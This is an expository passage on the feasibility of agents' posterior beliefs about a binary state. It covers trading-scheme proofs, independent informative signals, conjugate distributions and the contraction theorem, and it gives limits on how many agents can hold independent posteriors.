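We can also show the contradiction by counting defaults among 378 companies, 14 for each of the 27 combinations. Each company's score is the number of lenders at 11/14 minus the number at 3/14, and we add up the scores of the companies that default. Each lender is at 11/14 for 126 companies, 99 of which must default, and at 3/14 for another 126, 27 of which must default. The total must therefore be 3 × (99 − 27) = 216. But it can be at most 14 × 15 = 210, reached when every company with a positive score defaults and none with a negative score does.

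To profit from the three agents, the mediator has to both buy from and sell to the same agent, depending on her posterior. In the two-agent inequalities, he only buys from one agent and only sells to the other, always in whole units. No scheme of this kind earns him a profit here, whichever of the three agents he buys from or sells to.

To check this, suppose he sells to two agents and buys from the third, since he can't profit by only selling or only buying. Because the posteriors are independent, his need for stock depends only on how many posteriors he trades at with each agent. He should therefore sell at the highest posteriors and buy at the lowest, which leaves few schemes to compare. Some of them, such as not trading, break even. In the best of the others, he sells to two agents at 11/14 and buys from the third at 3/14 and 1/2. He earns 2/7 but may need stock worth 8/27, which is 2/189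 more. Selling to one agent and buying from two gives the same results, because swapping the two states and replacing every posterior x with 1 − x leaves the example unchanged.

Suppose the three posteriors in this example are 1/2 − d, 1/2 and 1/2 + d. The joint distribution for any two agents is feasible if d is at most 1/3, but the distribution for all three is feasible only if d is at most 5/18 ≈ 0.278. Schemes that only buy from or only sell to each agent can show this infeasibility only when d exceeds 8/27 ≈ 0.296. The example uses d = 2/7 ≈ 0.286, which is in the narrow range where the distribution is infeasible but these schemes can't show it.

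### Why whole units are enough for two agents

With two agents, we can replace any profitable scheme by one that trades only whole units in one direction with each agent. Suppose the mediator sells f(x_1) to Ann and buys g(x_2) from Bob, where either amount may be fractional or negative. If the agents' average posteriors differ, the mediator can profit by always selling one unit to the agent with the higher average and buying one from the other.

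If the averages are equal, adding the same constant to f and g changes neither the mediator's average income nor the stock he needs. We can therefore make both functions non-negative, and then scale them so that neither exceeds 1. Suppose the mediator draws a number s uniformly between 0 and 1, sells one unit to Ann if f(x_1) > s, and buys one from Bob if g(x_2) > s. Averaged over s, the payments are the same as in the original scheme. The average stock needed is also the same, because the mediator sells a unit without buying one with probability f − g when f exceeds g, and never does so otherwise. Some value of s must therefore give a scheme at least as profitable as the original.

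This argument fails with three agents. Suppose the mediator sells half a unit each to Ann and Carol and buys one unit from Bob, so that he needs no stock. If we draw s in the same way, half the time he sells one unit each to Ann and Carol but buys only one from Bob. The other half, he buys one unit from Bob and sells nothing. He therefore needs half a unit of stock on average, because the surplus in the second case counts as zero in the condition and does not offset the shortage in the first.

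### When the mediator must trade fractions

In the example with 3/14, the profitable scheme trades only whole units, in both directions. Sometimes that is not enough. In *Reconciliation of Probability Measures*, Bérard and Juillet study a related problem, in which several families of events each have their own probabilities and a single distribution must agree with all of them. With two families, comparing the probabilities of pairs of events is enough. With three, they construct examples in which every contradictory combination needs large whole-number weights, and no upper limit on the weights works for every example.

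We can adapt their construction to three lenders. Suppose 3 of 100 companies default. Each lender's posterior probability of default is 1/20 for 20 companies, 1/30 for 30 and 1/50 for 50, so each of her three groups must contain one default. The table also shows a profitable trading scheme.

| Row | Companies | Ann | Bob | Carol | Bought from Ann | Bought from Bob | Sold to Carol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
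| 1 | 10 | 1/20 | 1/30 | 1/20 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 10 | 1/30 | 1/20 | 1/20 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 10 | 1/20 | 1/20 | 1/50 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 20 | 1/50 | 1/30 | 1/50 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 20 | 1/30 | 1/50 | 1/50 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 6 | 30 | 1/50 | 1/50 | 1/30 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

Any two of the lenders can be right, but not all three. For example, Ann's and Bob's posteriors are correct if rows 3, 4 and 5 each contain one default. Carol's posterior of 1/30, however, requires a default in row 6. This is the only default among the companies for which Ann's posterior is 1/50, so there is none in row 4, and Bob's posterior of 1/50 similarly rules out row 5. Carol's posterior of 1/50 then requires a default in row 3. That is the only default allowed where Ann's or Bob's posterior is 1/20, so there is none in rows 1 and 2. But Carol's posterior of 1/20 requires one there.

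In the table's scheme, the mediator always buys exactly as much as it sells. Over the 100 companies, Carol pays 1/4 + 1/2 + 1 = 7/4, while Ann and Bob each receive 3/4, so the mediator makes a sure total profit of 1/4.

No scheme is profitable if, at each posterior, it buys one whole unit, sells one whole unit or doesn't trade. One unit traded at any posterior is worth 1 in total over the companies with that posterior, so the nine posteriors can bring in at most 9. If the mediator ever needs stock, he needs it for at least 10 companies, which could cost him at least 10. To be profitable, such a scheme would therefore have to never need stock.

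Let c_20, c_30 and c_50 be the amounts sold to Carol at 1/20, 1/30 and 1/50, and let u_20, u_30 and u_50 be the total amounts bought from Ann and Bob at those posteriors. Avoiding any need for stock requires

2c_20 ≤ u_20 + u_30,  2c_50 ≤ u_50 + u_30,  c_50 ≤ u_20,  c_30 ≤ u_50.

The first inequality combines rows 1 and 2, the second combines rows 4 and 5, and the last two come from rows 3 and 6. A profit in whole units also requires c_20 + c_30 + c_50 to exceed u_20 + u_30 + u_50 by at least 1. Together with the first and last inequalities, this condition gives c_50 ≥ c_20 + 1. Together with the middle two, it gives c_30 ≥ 2c_50 − c_20 + 1, so c_30 ≥ c_20 + 3. Trades of at most one unit cannot satisfy this, because selling one unit and buying one unit differ by only 2.

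Each link added to the chain from row 6 back to rows 1 and 2 at least doubles this gap. If each row contains enough companies, trading in whole units fails by a growing margin as the chain lengthens, and the mediator must trade ever finer fractions. So no fixed list of fractions can replace the full range from −1 to 1 in the theorem.

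## When can two agents hold informative beliefs that are independent of each other?

Some of the earlier examples had independent posteriors. Two lenders' posteriors can be independent if each is either 0.3 or 0.7, but not if each is either 0.1 or 0.9. Independence between informative beliefs is surprising because both agents are learning about the same state. If Ann's posterior is high, the state is probably high, and Bob's posterior tends to be high in that state too, so we would expect her posterior to help predict his.

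### Two kinds of independence

This reasoning is correct if the signals are independent given the state, a common assumption in models of private information. Suppose that p = 1/2 and that each agent's signal matches the state with probability 3/4, with independent errors. Each posterior is then 3/4 or 1/4. The two posteriors agree when both signals are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 9/16 + 1/16 = 5/8, so the posteriors are positively correlated.

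The same happens with any signals that are independent given the state. The posteriors then vary together only because their averages differ between the two states. By the calibration identity, agent i's average posterior is E[x_i²]/p in the high state and (p − E[x_i²])/(1 − p) in the low state. The difference between these is Var(x_i)/[p(1 − p)], which gives

Cov(x_1, x_2) = Var(x_1) · Var(x_2) / [p(1 − p)].

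This is positive whenever both posteriors vary. Informative beliefs therefore can't be independent given the state and also independent overall.

But signals need not be independent given the state. A negative relation between the posteriors within the states can exactly cancel the positive covariance. This can happen when the agents observe separate causes of the state. Suppose a company defaults if its losses at home and abroad together exceed its reserves. Ann sees the losses at home, Bob sees the losses abroad, and the two are independent. Then Ann's posterior is independent of Bob's. But among the companies that default, those with small losses at home must have large losses abroad.

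*Private Private Information* (He, Sandomirskiy and Tamuz, 2021) uses its title phrase for signals that are independent of each other but informative about the state. Other agents don't see an ordinary private signal, but they may be able to infer something about it from their own signals. Arieli and colleagues give the example of a consulting firm that advises competing clients and wants none of them to learn anything about the advice the others receive.

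### Uniform beliefs

Let p = 1/2, and suppose the two posteriors are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, so that every point in the unit square is equally likely. We found earlier that the state must then be high in the triangle above the line x_1 + x_2 = 1 and low in the triangle below it. We therefore draw a pair of signals uniformly from the upper triangle in the high state and from the lower triangle in the low state. Ann sees the first signal and Bob sees the second. Arieli and colleagues credit this information structure to Gutmann and colleagues.

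Each triangle has area 1/2, so the density of signals is 2 inside the triangle that matches the state. Each state has probability 1/2, so the overall density is 1 everywhere in the square. The signals are therefore independent and uniform.

If Ann's signal is s, the state is high exactly when Bob's signal exceeds 1 − s, which has probability s. Her posterior therefore equals her signal, and by symmetry Bob's posterior equals his own signal.

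If Ann's posterior is 0.3, for example, she still considers every posterior of Bob's equally likely. But she knows that the state is high exactly when his posterior is above 0.7.

We can also prove feasibility from the two-agent inequalities, without finding the triangles. Let A_1 be a set of Ann's posteriors with probability 1 − a, and A_2 a set of Bob's with probability b. Independence gives

Pr(x_1 ∈ A_1 and x_2 ∉ A_2) = (1 − a)(1 − b).

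This must be at least the integral of x over A_1 minus the integral over A_2. For given a and b, that difference is largest if A_1 contains the highest posteriors and A_2 the lowest, so that A_1 = [a, 1] and A_2 = [0, b]. The difference is then (1 − a²)/2 − b²/2. The inequality becomes

(1 − a)(1 − b) ≥ (1 − a² − b²)/2,

which simplifies to (a + b − 1)² ≥ 0. This always holds, so the uniform distribution is feasible.

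### Why cut-offs are enough for independent beliefs

The step of pushing the sets to the ends of the interval works for all independent beliefs. In the sum form of the two-agent condition, independence replaces P(B × C) with a product:

∫_B x dP_1(x) + ∫_C x dP_2(x) ≤ p + P_1(B) · P_2(C).

Burdzy and Pitman cite a theorem of Gutmann and colleagues that this condition only needs to be checked for upper intervals, B = (s, 1] and C = (t, 1]. These intervals are enough because the right side depends only on the probabilities of B and C, while the left side is largest when these sets contain the highest posteriors.

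If some posteriors have positive probability, there may be no upper interval with exactly the same probability as B. We can then include only a fraction of the lowest posterior in the interval. The gap between the two sides of the inequality is linear in this fraction, so it is smallest when the fraction is 0 or 1, both of which give upper intervals.

The earlier examples in which cut-offs failed to reveal infeasibility all had dependent posteriors.

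Gutmann and colleagues also proved that if independent beliefs are feasible, there is a compatible φ that never decreases as either posterior rises. In the corresponding information structure, a higher posterior for one agent, with the other's held fixed, never makes the high state less likely.

### The contraction theorem

Suppose that p = 1/2 and that both posteriors have the same distribution ν, which is symmetric around 1/2 (if x has distribution ν, so does 1 − x). Arieli and colleagues proved that two independent posteriors with distribution ν are feasible if and only if ν is a *mean-preserving contraction* of the uniform distribution on [0, 1].

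This means that we can produce ν by adding noise to a uniform number u. From u we generate a second number v, possibly at random, such that v has distribution ν and the average of u given v is v. Let F(x) be the probability that a posterior with distribution ν is at most x. An equivalent test is that ν has mean 1/2 and

H(y) = ∫_0^y F(x) dx − y²/2 ≤ 0 for every y between 0 and 1.

To prove that a contraction is feasible, we start with the triangles, where the agents receive independent uniform signals u_1 and u_2. From each u_i, we generate a noisy signal v_i as in the definition, using separate noise for each agent, unrelated to the state. Each agent sees only her noisy signal, so her posterior is the average of u_i given v_i, which is v_i. The two noisy signals are independent because each depends only on one agent's uniform signal and her own noise.

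For example, we could tell each agent whether her number is above or below 1/2, but give her the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time. An agent who hears "above" then has a posterior of 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.7, and one who hears "below" has a posterior of 0.3. The two agents' posteriors are independent.

Independent noise also preserves feasibility for other priors and for more agents, provided the original posteriors are independent and feasible. Arieli and colleagues prove this with trading schemes. If the mediator could profit from the noisier posteriors, he could trade with each agent, at her original posterior, the average amount he would have traded with her once the noise was added. This would bring in the same money on average without requiring more stock, so he could also profit from the original posteriors.

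For the converse, suppose that ν is symmetric but is not a contraction of the uniform distribution. Then H is positive somewhere. Since H(0) = H(1) = 0, it has a positive maximum at some y between 0 and 1. The slope of H at x is F(x) − x. F can only jump upwards, and a jump at y would make the slope increase there, which is impossible at a maximum. So F has no jump at y, and F(y) = y.

The sets A_1 = [1 − y, 1] and A_2 = [0, y] now violate the two-agent inequality:

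1. Both sets have probability y, by symmetry and because F(y) = y. Since the posteriors are independent, the left side of the inequality is y(1 − y).
2. Integration by parts gives ∫_{A_2} x dν(x) = y · F(y) − ∫_0^y F(x) dx = y²/2 − H(y).
3. By symmetry, the integral of x over A_1 is y minus this amount, or y − y²/2 + H(y).
4. The difference between the integrals is y(1 − y) + 2H(y), which exceeds the left side by 2H(y).

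For independent posteriors of 0.1 and 0.9, H reaches its maximum of 0.075 at y = 1/2. The inequality fails by 0.15, the same shortfall we found earlier by counting defaults, so the posteriors are infeasible.

### How accurate can symmetric beliefs be?

The condition at y = 1/2 limits how accurately each agent can guess the state. An agent who guesses the state she considers more likely is right with probability 1/2 + E|x − 1/2|. By symmetry, H(1/2) ≤ 0 means that E|x − 1/2| is at most 1/4. So if two agents' posteriors are independent, symmetric and identically distributed, each agent can guess correctly with probability at most 3/4.

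If each posterior is either r or 1 − r, with r above 1/2, then H is largest at y = 1/2, so only the condition at that point matters. The posteriors can be independent exactly when r is at most 3/4, which the formula c ≥ 2r − 1 also implies. For the uniform distribution, the probability of a correct guess is also exactly 3/4.

For other distributions, meeting this limit on accuracy may not be enough for independence. Suppose each agent is certain that the state is high with probability 0.05, certain that it is low with probability 0.05, and otherwise has a posterior of 1/2. Each guesses correctly only 55 per cent of the time. But if the posteriors were independent, Ann would be certain of the high state and Bob certain of the low one with probability 0.05², which is impossible under a common prior. The test detects this at y = 0.05, where H(y) = 0.05²/2.

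Arieli and colleagues also apply the theorem to Gaussian signals. Suppose that each agent's signal has a normal distribution with variance 1, and that its mean is d in the high state and −d in the low state, with d > 0. An agent who sees s has the posterior

x(s) = e^(ds) / (e^(ds) + e^(−ds)).

She guesses that the state is high when s is positive, and she is right with probability Φ(d), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Independence therefore requires Φ(d) ≤ 3/4, or d ≤ 0.674, so the two means can be at most about 1.35 standard deviations apart.

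This condition is also sufficient. Extremely strong Gaussian signals are so rare that F(y) is above y when y is close to 1. Arieli and colleagues show that F(y) equals y at most once between 1/2 and 1. As y increases from 1/2 to 1, H therefore either rises throughout or first falls and then rises, so its maximum on this interval is at y = 1/2 or y = 1. Since H(1) = 0 and H is symmetric around 1/2, only the condition at y = 1/2 needs to be checked.

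If the Gaussian errors are independent given the state, the posteriors are positively correlated for every d. The posteriors can be independent only if the signals are dependent given the state. By the theorem, a joint distribution of signals that makes the posteriors independent exists for d up to 0.674.

### Asymmetric beliefs can be more accurate

The limit of 3/4 depends on symmetry. Let a = 1/√2 ≈ 0.707. Suppose p = 1/2 and each agent's posterior is 1 − a ≈ 0.293 with probability a, and 1 with probability 1 − a. The mean posterior is a(1 − a) + (1 − a) = 1 − a² = 1/2.

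Arieli and colleagues show that two independent posteriors with this distribution are feasible. We can describe their information structure with two independent coins that each land heads with probability 1 − a. Ann sees one coin and Bob sees the other. The state is low if both land tails, which has probability a² = 1/2, and high otherwise. An agent who sees a head is certain that the state is high. If an agent sees a tail, the state is high only if the other coin landed heads, so her posterior is 1 − a.

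Each agent's best guess is right with probability a · a + (1 − a) · 1 = 3/2 − a ≈ 0.793. This is more than 3/4, so the distribution can't be a contraction of the uniform one.

### Unequal beliefs

Work by He and colleagues dropped the assumptions that the two agents' distributions are identical and symmetric and that the prior is 1/2. Their condition is easiest to understand if we fix the distribution of Ann's posterior and ask how much Bob can learn.

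Let F_1 be the cumulative distribution function of Ann's posterior. Draw x_1 from this distribution, and draw a number u uniformly between 0 and 1, independently of x_1. Ann sees x_1, Bob sees u, and the state is high if x_1 + u > 1. Ann's posterior is the probability that u exceeds 1 − x_1, which is x_1. Bob's posterior is the probability that x_1 exceeds 1 − u, which is

1 − F_1(1 − u).

He and colleagues call the distribution of this posterior the *conjugate* of Ann's distribution. Its cumulative distribution function is

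F̂_1(x) = 1 − F_1^(−1)(1 − x),

where F_1^(−1)(q) is the smallest y for which F_1(y) ≥ q. Its graph is the reflection of the graph of F_1 in the line from the top left to the bottom right of the unit square. The uniform distribution is its own conjugate, and the construction then gives the two triangles.

He and colleagues proved that two independent posteriors are feasible if and only if the distribution of Bob's is a mean-preserving contraction of the conjugate of Ann's. Equivalently, the two posteriors must have the same mean, and their cumulative distribution functions must satisfy

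∫_y^1 F_2(x) dx ≥ ∫_y^1 F̂_1(x) dx for every y between 0 and 1.

If Bob's distribution is a contraction of the conjugate, we can produce it by adding noise to his signal. For the converse, take any set C of Bob's posteriors and let m be its probability. Given Ann's posterior x_1, the state is high with probability x_1. By independence, Bob's posterior is in C with probability m. The probability that both happen is at most the smaller of the two, so averaging over x_1 gives

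∫_C x dP_2(x) ≤ E[min{x_1, m}].

The conjugate reaches this bound for every m. Under it, Bob's highest posteriors with total probability m occur when u is above 1 − m, and his posterior integrates over those cases to ∫_0^m (1 − F_1(t)) dt = E[min{x_1, m}]. So for any m, no feasible distribution gives Bob's highest posteriors a larger integral than the conjugate does. Since the means are also equal, Bob's distribution is a contraction of the conjugate.

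Suppose that p = 1/2 and that Ann's posterior is r or 1 − r, where r > 1/2. Under the conjugate, Bob learns the state with probability 2(1 − r) and otherwise learns nothing. If Ann's posteriors are 0.9 and 0.1, Bob can learn the state at most 20 per cent of the time. His best guess is then right with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. If Bob's posterior also takes only two values, r_2 and 1 − r_2, where r_2 > 1/2, the two posteriors can be independent exactly when r + r_2 ≤ 3/2.

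### The most informative independent beliefs

An agent is better informed in Blackwell's sense if her new distribution of posteriors is a mean-preserving spread of the old one. She can then do at least as well in every decision that depends on the state. He and colleagues call a pair of independent signals *Blackwell–Pareto optimal* if no other pair of independent signals informs both agents at least as well and one of them better. They proved that a pair is optimal if and only if the two agents' distributions of posteriors are conjugates.

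One direction follows from the feasibility condition. If Bob's distribution is not the conjugate of Ann's, replacing it with the conjugate informs him better without changing Ann's beliefs. For the other direction, spreading out Ann's posteriors can only reduce E[min{x_1, m}], so the conjugate becomes less informative as Ann becomes better informed. If Bob already has the conjugate, informing Ann better would therefore make him less informed. At one extreme, Ann learns the state and Bob learns nothing.

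The uniform distribution is its own conjugate, so the triangles are optimal. Independent posteriors of 1/4 and 3/4 are not optimal, even though r can't be higher than 3/4 if both agents have the same two posteriors. These posteriors come from the example with three fair coins, where the majority decides the state, Ann sees the first coin, Bob sees the second, and nobody sees the third. If we also show Bob the third coin, he knows the state when his two coins match and has a posterior of 1/2 when they differ. His information is still independent of Ann's, and the distribution of his posterior is now the conjugate of hers.

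He and colleagues generalise this step in their own proof. They represent an information structure as a region of the unit square. Each agent's signal is uniformly distributed along one side, and the state is high when the pair of signals falls in the region. If a different region gives every signal the same posterior as the first, we can average the two structures without changing anyone's beliefs. In the averaged structure, the two signals together no longer always determine the state. An extra random number, independent of both signals, can settle the remaining uncertainty. Showing this number to one agent makes her better informed and keeps her information independent of the other agent's.

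An optimal structure must therefore correspond to a region that its projections onto the two sides determine uniquely. Lorentz showed in 1949 that these are exactly the regions we can get by reordering the signals along each side of an *upward-closed* region, meaning one that contains every point above and to the right of each of its points.

The optimal structures divide information in very different ways, and choosing between them requires an objective. Suppose that p = 1/2 and that each agent gains 1 for guessing the state correctly and loses 1 for guessing wrong. If Ann learns the state and Bob learns nothing, their expected payoffs add up to 1. The triangles also give a total of 1. The asymmetric coins give 4 − 2√2 ≈ 1.17, which He and colleagues show is the highest total possible with independent signals. (They use the mirror image, in which the posteriors are 0 and 0.707.) Whatever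 decisions the two agents face, the highest total expected payoff can be achieved by a structure in which one agent has at most two posteriors and the other at most three.

### Where independence is a requirement

In some games, the players' signals have to be independent. Suppose Ann and Bob play rock-paper-scissors, and an outsider recommends an action to each based on a state that doesn't affect their payoffs. If Ann's recommendation revealed anything about Bob's, she could exploit it, and Bob would do better to ignore his recommendation and play at random. Kevin He and colleagues prove that in any two-player zero-sum game with a unique equilibrium, recommendations that the players are willing to follow must be independent.

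This limits how strongly the outsider can correlate the players' actions with the state. Suppose the two states are equally likely, and he gains 1 for each player who chooses scissors in the high state or rock in the low state. If he could dictate their actions, he would gain 2. With recommendations that the players will follow, he can gain at most 10/9 on average, compared with 2/3 if the recommendations are unrelated to the state.

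He and colleagues also apply their results to a recommender who knows whether a job applicant is qualified and wants to tell an employer as much as possible without revealing anything about the applicant's age. Age corresponds to Ann's signal and the recommendation to Bob's. When the state is binary, the conjugate gives a single recommendation that is best for any decision the employer faces. If x_1 is the probability that someone of the applicant's age is qualified, the recommender draws a number uniformly from [1 − x_1, 1] for a qualified applicant and from [0, 1 − x_1] for an unqualified one, and reports only this number.

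Suppose there are 40 older applicants, of whom 30 are qualified, and 40 younger ones, of whom 10 are qualified. The best recommendation is then equivalent to one of three reports:

| | Reported as qualified | Reported as unqualified | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older applicants | 10 | 10 | 20, all qualified |
| Younger applicants | 10 | 10 | 20, all unqualified |

Every verdict is correct, and both age groups receive the three reports equally often. This is the fairness requirement known as statistical parity, as He and colleagues point out. In this example, meeting it leaves the employer with no information about half of the applicants. It also protects applicants only if the employer doesn't know their age from another source. An employer who knows it can infer from a missing verdict that an older applicant is qualified and a younger one is not.

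## Why do independent beliefs become impossible as agents are added?

Two or three lenders whose posteriors are always 1/4 or 3/4 can hold them independently, but four cannot. The uncertainty about the state is limited, and agents with independent posteriors can't all resolve the same part of it. Any number of agents can receive signals that are independent given the state, because their posteriors are then positively correlated.

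### A limit on the total variance

Let θ be 1 in the high state and 0 in the low state, so that its variance is p(1 − p). By the calibration identity, the average of θ · x_i is the average of x_i², and therefore

Cov(θ, x_i) = E[x_i²] − p² = Var(x_i).

If the posteriors are independent, their covariances with each other are zero. In geometric terms, the deviations x_i − p are orthogonal. We now compare θ − p with the sum of these deviations. The average squared difference is

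E[(θ − p − Σ_i (x_i − p))²] = p(1 − p) − 2 Σ_i Var(x_i) + Σ_i Var(x_i) = p(1 − p) − Σ_i Var(x_i).

An average of squares can't be negative, so

Σ_i Var(x_i) ≤ p(1 − p).

He et al. prove this inequality and note that it holds whenever the posteriors are uncorrelated, even if they are not independent. If every agent's posterior has the same variance v > 0, there can be at most p(1 − p)/v agents, so only finitely many agents can hold independent, informative posteriors with the same distribution.

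Meeting the limit is necessary for independence but not sufficient. In the example with a prior of 0.3, Ann's posterior of 0.6 or 0.1 has a variance of 0.06, and p(1 − p) is 0.21, so the inequality allows three lenders with independent posteriors distributed like hers. But even two are impossible. If Ann's and Bob's posteriors were independent, both would be 0.6 for only 16 of the 100 companies. Yet each lender has a posterior of 0.6 for 24 of the 30 companies that default, so both must have it for at least 18 of those 30.

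The two sides are equal only if θ always equals p + Σ_i (x_i − p), so the sum of the posteriors can take only two values. If two or more independent posteriors vary, their sum takes at least three values. Equality therefore requires that one agent learns the state and the others learn nothing. For example, if the prior is 1/2 and each agent's posterior is either 0.4 or 0.6 with equal probability, each posterior has a variance of 0.01. The variances of 25 independent posteriors would sum to exactly the limit of 0.25, which is impossible because no agent learns the state, so at most 24 agents can hold such posteriors independently.

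Kevin He and colleagues prove a similar limit for information measured in bits. The uncertainty about a state with probability p is its entropy, H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). An agent's information is the average amount by which her signal reduces this entropy, H(p) − E[H(x_i)]. If the signals are independent, the agents' information adds up to at most H(p), and to less than H(p) if two or more of them are informed.

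When p = 1/2, the entropy limit adds nothing to the variance limit, because 1 − H(x) never exceeds 4(x − 1/2)². It can be stricter when the high state is unlikely. Suppose that 10 per cent of companies default and each lender's posterior is either 0 or 0.2, with equal probability. The variance limit allows eight independent lenders. The entropy limit allows four, because each lender has 0.108 bits of information about default and the total available is 0.469 bits. The true maximum is three. No lender can have a posterior of 0 for a company that defaults, so all n lenders must be at 0.2 whenever a company defaults. Under independence they are all at 0.2 with probability 1/2^n, which must therefore be at least the default rate of 0.1.

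### Three uniform beliefs

When p = 1/2, two agents can have independent posteriors that are uniform between 0 and 1, but three cannot. Each posterior has a variance of 1/12, so three would have a total variance of 1/4, which equals p(1 − p). By the argument about equality, x_1 + x_2 + x_3 − 1 would always have to be 0 or 1, which is impossible for independent uniform posteriors.

Arieli and colleagues prove the same result with a trading scheme. The mediator sells one unit to every agent whose posterior is above 2/3 and buys one from every agent whose posterior is below 1/3. From each agent he earns, on average,

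∫_{2/3}^1 x dx − ∫_0^{1/3} x dx = 5/18 − 1/18 = 2/9,

or 6/9 in total. He needs stock only when he sells to more agents than he buys from. Each agent's posterior is equally likely to be in the bottom, middle or top third, which gives 27 equally likely combinations, as in the example with 3/14. The average amount of stock is again 15/27 = 5/9. His expected profit is therefore at least 1/9, so the distribution is infeasible, even though any two of the three agents have a feasible joint distribution.

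### A general bound from trading

Arieli and colleagues also use trading to prove that n independent copies of any informative belief become infeasible once n is large enough. Split the distribution of the posterior at its median into an upper and a lower half, each with probability 1/2. (If the median itself has positive probability, we may have to divide that probability between the halves.) Let g be the integral of x over the upper half minus its integral over the lower half. For posteriors of 0.4 and 0.6, g is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. The distribution is infeasible whenever

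⌊n/2⌋ > 1/(8g²),

where ⌊n/2⌋ is n/2 rounded down.

To prove this, let k = ⌊n/2⌋ and ignore the last agent if n is odd. The mediator sells one unit to each of k agents whenever that agent's posterior is in the upper half, and buys one unit from each of the other k agents whenever that agent's posterior is in the lower half.

1. His average income is k times the integral over the upper half minus k times the integral over the lower half, which is kg.
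2. Let S be the number of units he sells and B the number he buys. Both have the distribution of the number of heads in k tosses of a fair coin, and they are independent. Their difference S − B has mean 0 and variance k/2, so its average absolute value is at most √(k/2).
3. He needs stock only when S exceeds B. By symmetry, the average amount is half the average absolute difference, or at most √(k/8).
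4. The scheme is therefore profitable if kg > √(k/8), which is equivalent to k > 1/(8g²).

The income grows in proportion to k, but the stock grows only in proportion to √k, because most purchases and sales cancel out. (The 2020 text of this proof has the signs of the scheme reversed. The mediator would then sell at low posteriors and buy at high ones, and lose money.)

The trading bound never excludes more than the variance limit does. The gap g equals the posterior's average distance from its median, which is at most its standard deviation, so if 2k exceeds 1/(4g²), it also exceeds p(1 − p)/Var(x_i). For the uniform distribution, g is 1/4, and the trading bound excludes only six or more agents, although three are already too many. For posteriors of 0.4 and 0.6, it excludes 26 or more. The proof's advantage is that it provides a specific scheme whose cost we can calculate exactly.

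### Counting the agents who hold each belief

The exact limit for beliefs with two values comes from a different version of the feasibility problem. In *A Population's Feasible Posterior Beliefs*, Arieli and Babichenko (2022) consider an analyst who sees how many agents hold each posterior but not which agents. This makes the problem easier, and the form of the feasibility test does not become more complicated as the population grows.

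Suppose the prior is p and each of n agents has a posterior of either a or b, with a < p < b. By the martingale condition, each agent has posterior b with probability q = (p − a)/(b − a). By calibration, the agent has it with probability bq/p in the high state and (1 − b)q/(1 − p) in the low state. These are also the average shares of agents with posterior b in each state. For example, if p = 1/2, a = 1/4 and b = 3/4, on average three quarters of the agents have posterior b in the high state and one quarter in the low state.

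Let K be the number of agents whose posterior is b. Arieli and Babichenko prove that a distribution of the share K/n is feasible if and only if it is a mean-preserving spread of the distribution that puts probability p on bq/p and 1 − p on (1 − b)q/(1 − p). This means the distribution of K/n can be split into a part for the high state, with total probability p and mean bq/p, and a part for the low state, with total probability 1 − p and mean (1 − b)q/(1 − p).

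The condition is necessary because every information structure divides the distribution in this way. To show that it is sufficient, take any such division and build the signals as follows:

1. Draw the number K from the part that belongs to the actual state.
2. Choose K of the n agents at random, with every group of that size equally likely.
3. Tell the chosen agents "b" and the others "a".

In each state, an agent hears "b" with probability equal to the average share for that state. Calibration requires these probabilities, so her posterior is b if she hears "b" and a if she hears "a".

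Assigning the smallest shares to the low state until their total probability is 1 − p gives that state its lowest possible average share. If the overall average share is q, a division exists exactly when this lowest average is at most (1 − b)q/(1 − p).

Arieli and Babichenko give an example with nine agents, a prior of 1/2 and posteriors of 1/4 and 3/4. The number of agents with posterior 3/4 can be uniformly distributed from 0 to 9, because in the lower half of this distribution, 0 to 4, an average of 2/9 of the agents have that posterior, which is less than 1/4. The number can't be uniformly distributed from 1 to 8, because the average in the lower half, 1 to 4, is then 2.5/9, or about 0.278, which is more than 1/4.

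An infeasible joint distribution can have a feasible distribution of counts. Suppose the posteriors of Ann, Bob and Carol are (1/3, 1/3, 2/3) half of the time and (2/3, 2/3, 1/3) the other half. Ann's posterior is 1/3 exactly when Carol's is 2/3, which Aumann's theorem rules out. But if we only count the agents at each posterior, one or two of the three have a posterior of 2/3, with equal probability. This distribution of counts is feasible because we can choose two agents at random in the high state and one in the low state, and tell only the chosen agents "2/3".

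If the posteriors are independent and identically distributed, however, the joint distribution is feasible if and only if the distribution of counts is. This is because all assignments with the same number of agents at b are equally likely, and the random choice of agents in the construction reproduces exactly this distribution.

### The exact limit for two-valued beliefs

Suppose that p = 1/2 and that n agents have independent posteriors, each equal to a or 1 − a, with a < 1/2. The number of agents with the higher posterior has the same distribution as the number of heads in n tosses of a fair coin. In the low state, the average share of agents with the higher posterior must be a. By the test above, the joint distribution of posteriors is feasible exactly when the average share of heads in the lower half of its distribution is at most a.

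When the number of agents is odd, n = 2m + 1, the lower half consists of the cases with more tails than heads. The average share of heads in these cases is the probability that a particular coin lands heads given that tails are in the majority. Both events occur when the coin lands heads, which has probability 1/2, and at least m + 1 of the other 2m coins land tails. Dividing by the probability of a tails majority, also 1/2, gives the average share of heads as the probability that more than half of the other 2m coins land tails.

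Those 2m coins are evenly split with probability C(2m, m)/2^(2m), where C(2m, m) is the number of ways to choose m of them. Otherwise, heads and tails are equally likely to be in the majority. The required probability is therefore half of 1 − C(2m, m)/2^(2m), and the posteriors are feasible if and only if

a ≥ 1/2 − C(2m, m)/2^(2m+1).

If n = 2m, the lower half of the distribution includes half of the even splits, and we can toss an extra coin to decide which ones. The lower half then consists of the cases where tails are in the majority among 2m + 1 coins. The average share of heads among the original 2m coins is the same as for n = 2m + 1, so the condition on a is also the same.

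| Agents (n) | Lowest possible a | Highest possible 1 − a |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 or 5 | 0.3125 | 0.6875 |
| 6 or 7 | 0.34375 | 0.65625 |
| 14 or 15 | 0.3953 | 0.6047 |
| 16 or 17 | 0.4018 | 0.5982 |
| Large n | about 1/2 − 1/√(2πn) | about 1/2 + 1/√(2πn) |

Fifteen agents can therefore hold independent posteriors that are each either 0.4 or 0.6, but sixteen can't. With 100 agents, the two values can be no further apart than about 0.46 and 0.54. When the values are as far apart as possible in a large population, the variances of the posteriors add up to about 1/(2π) ≈ 0.159, or 64 per cent of what the variance limit would allow.

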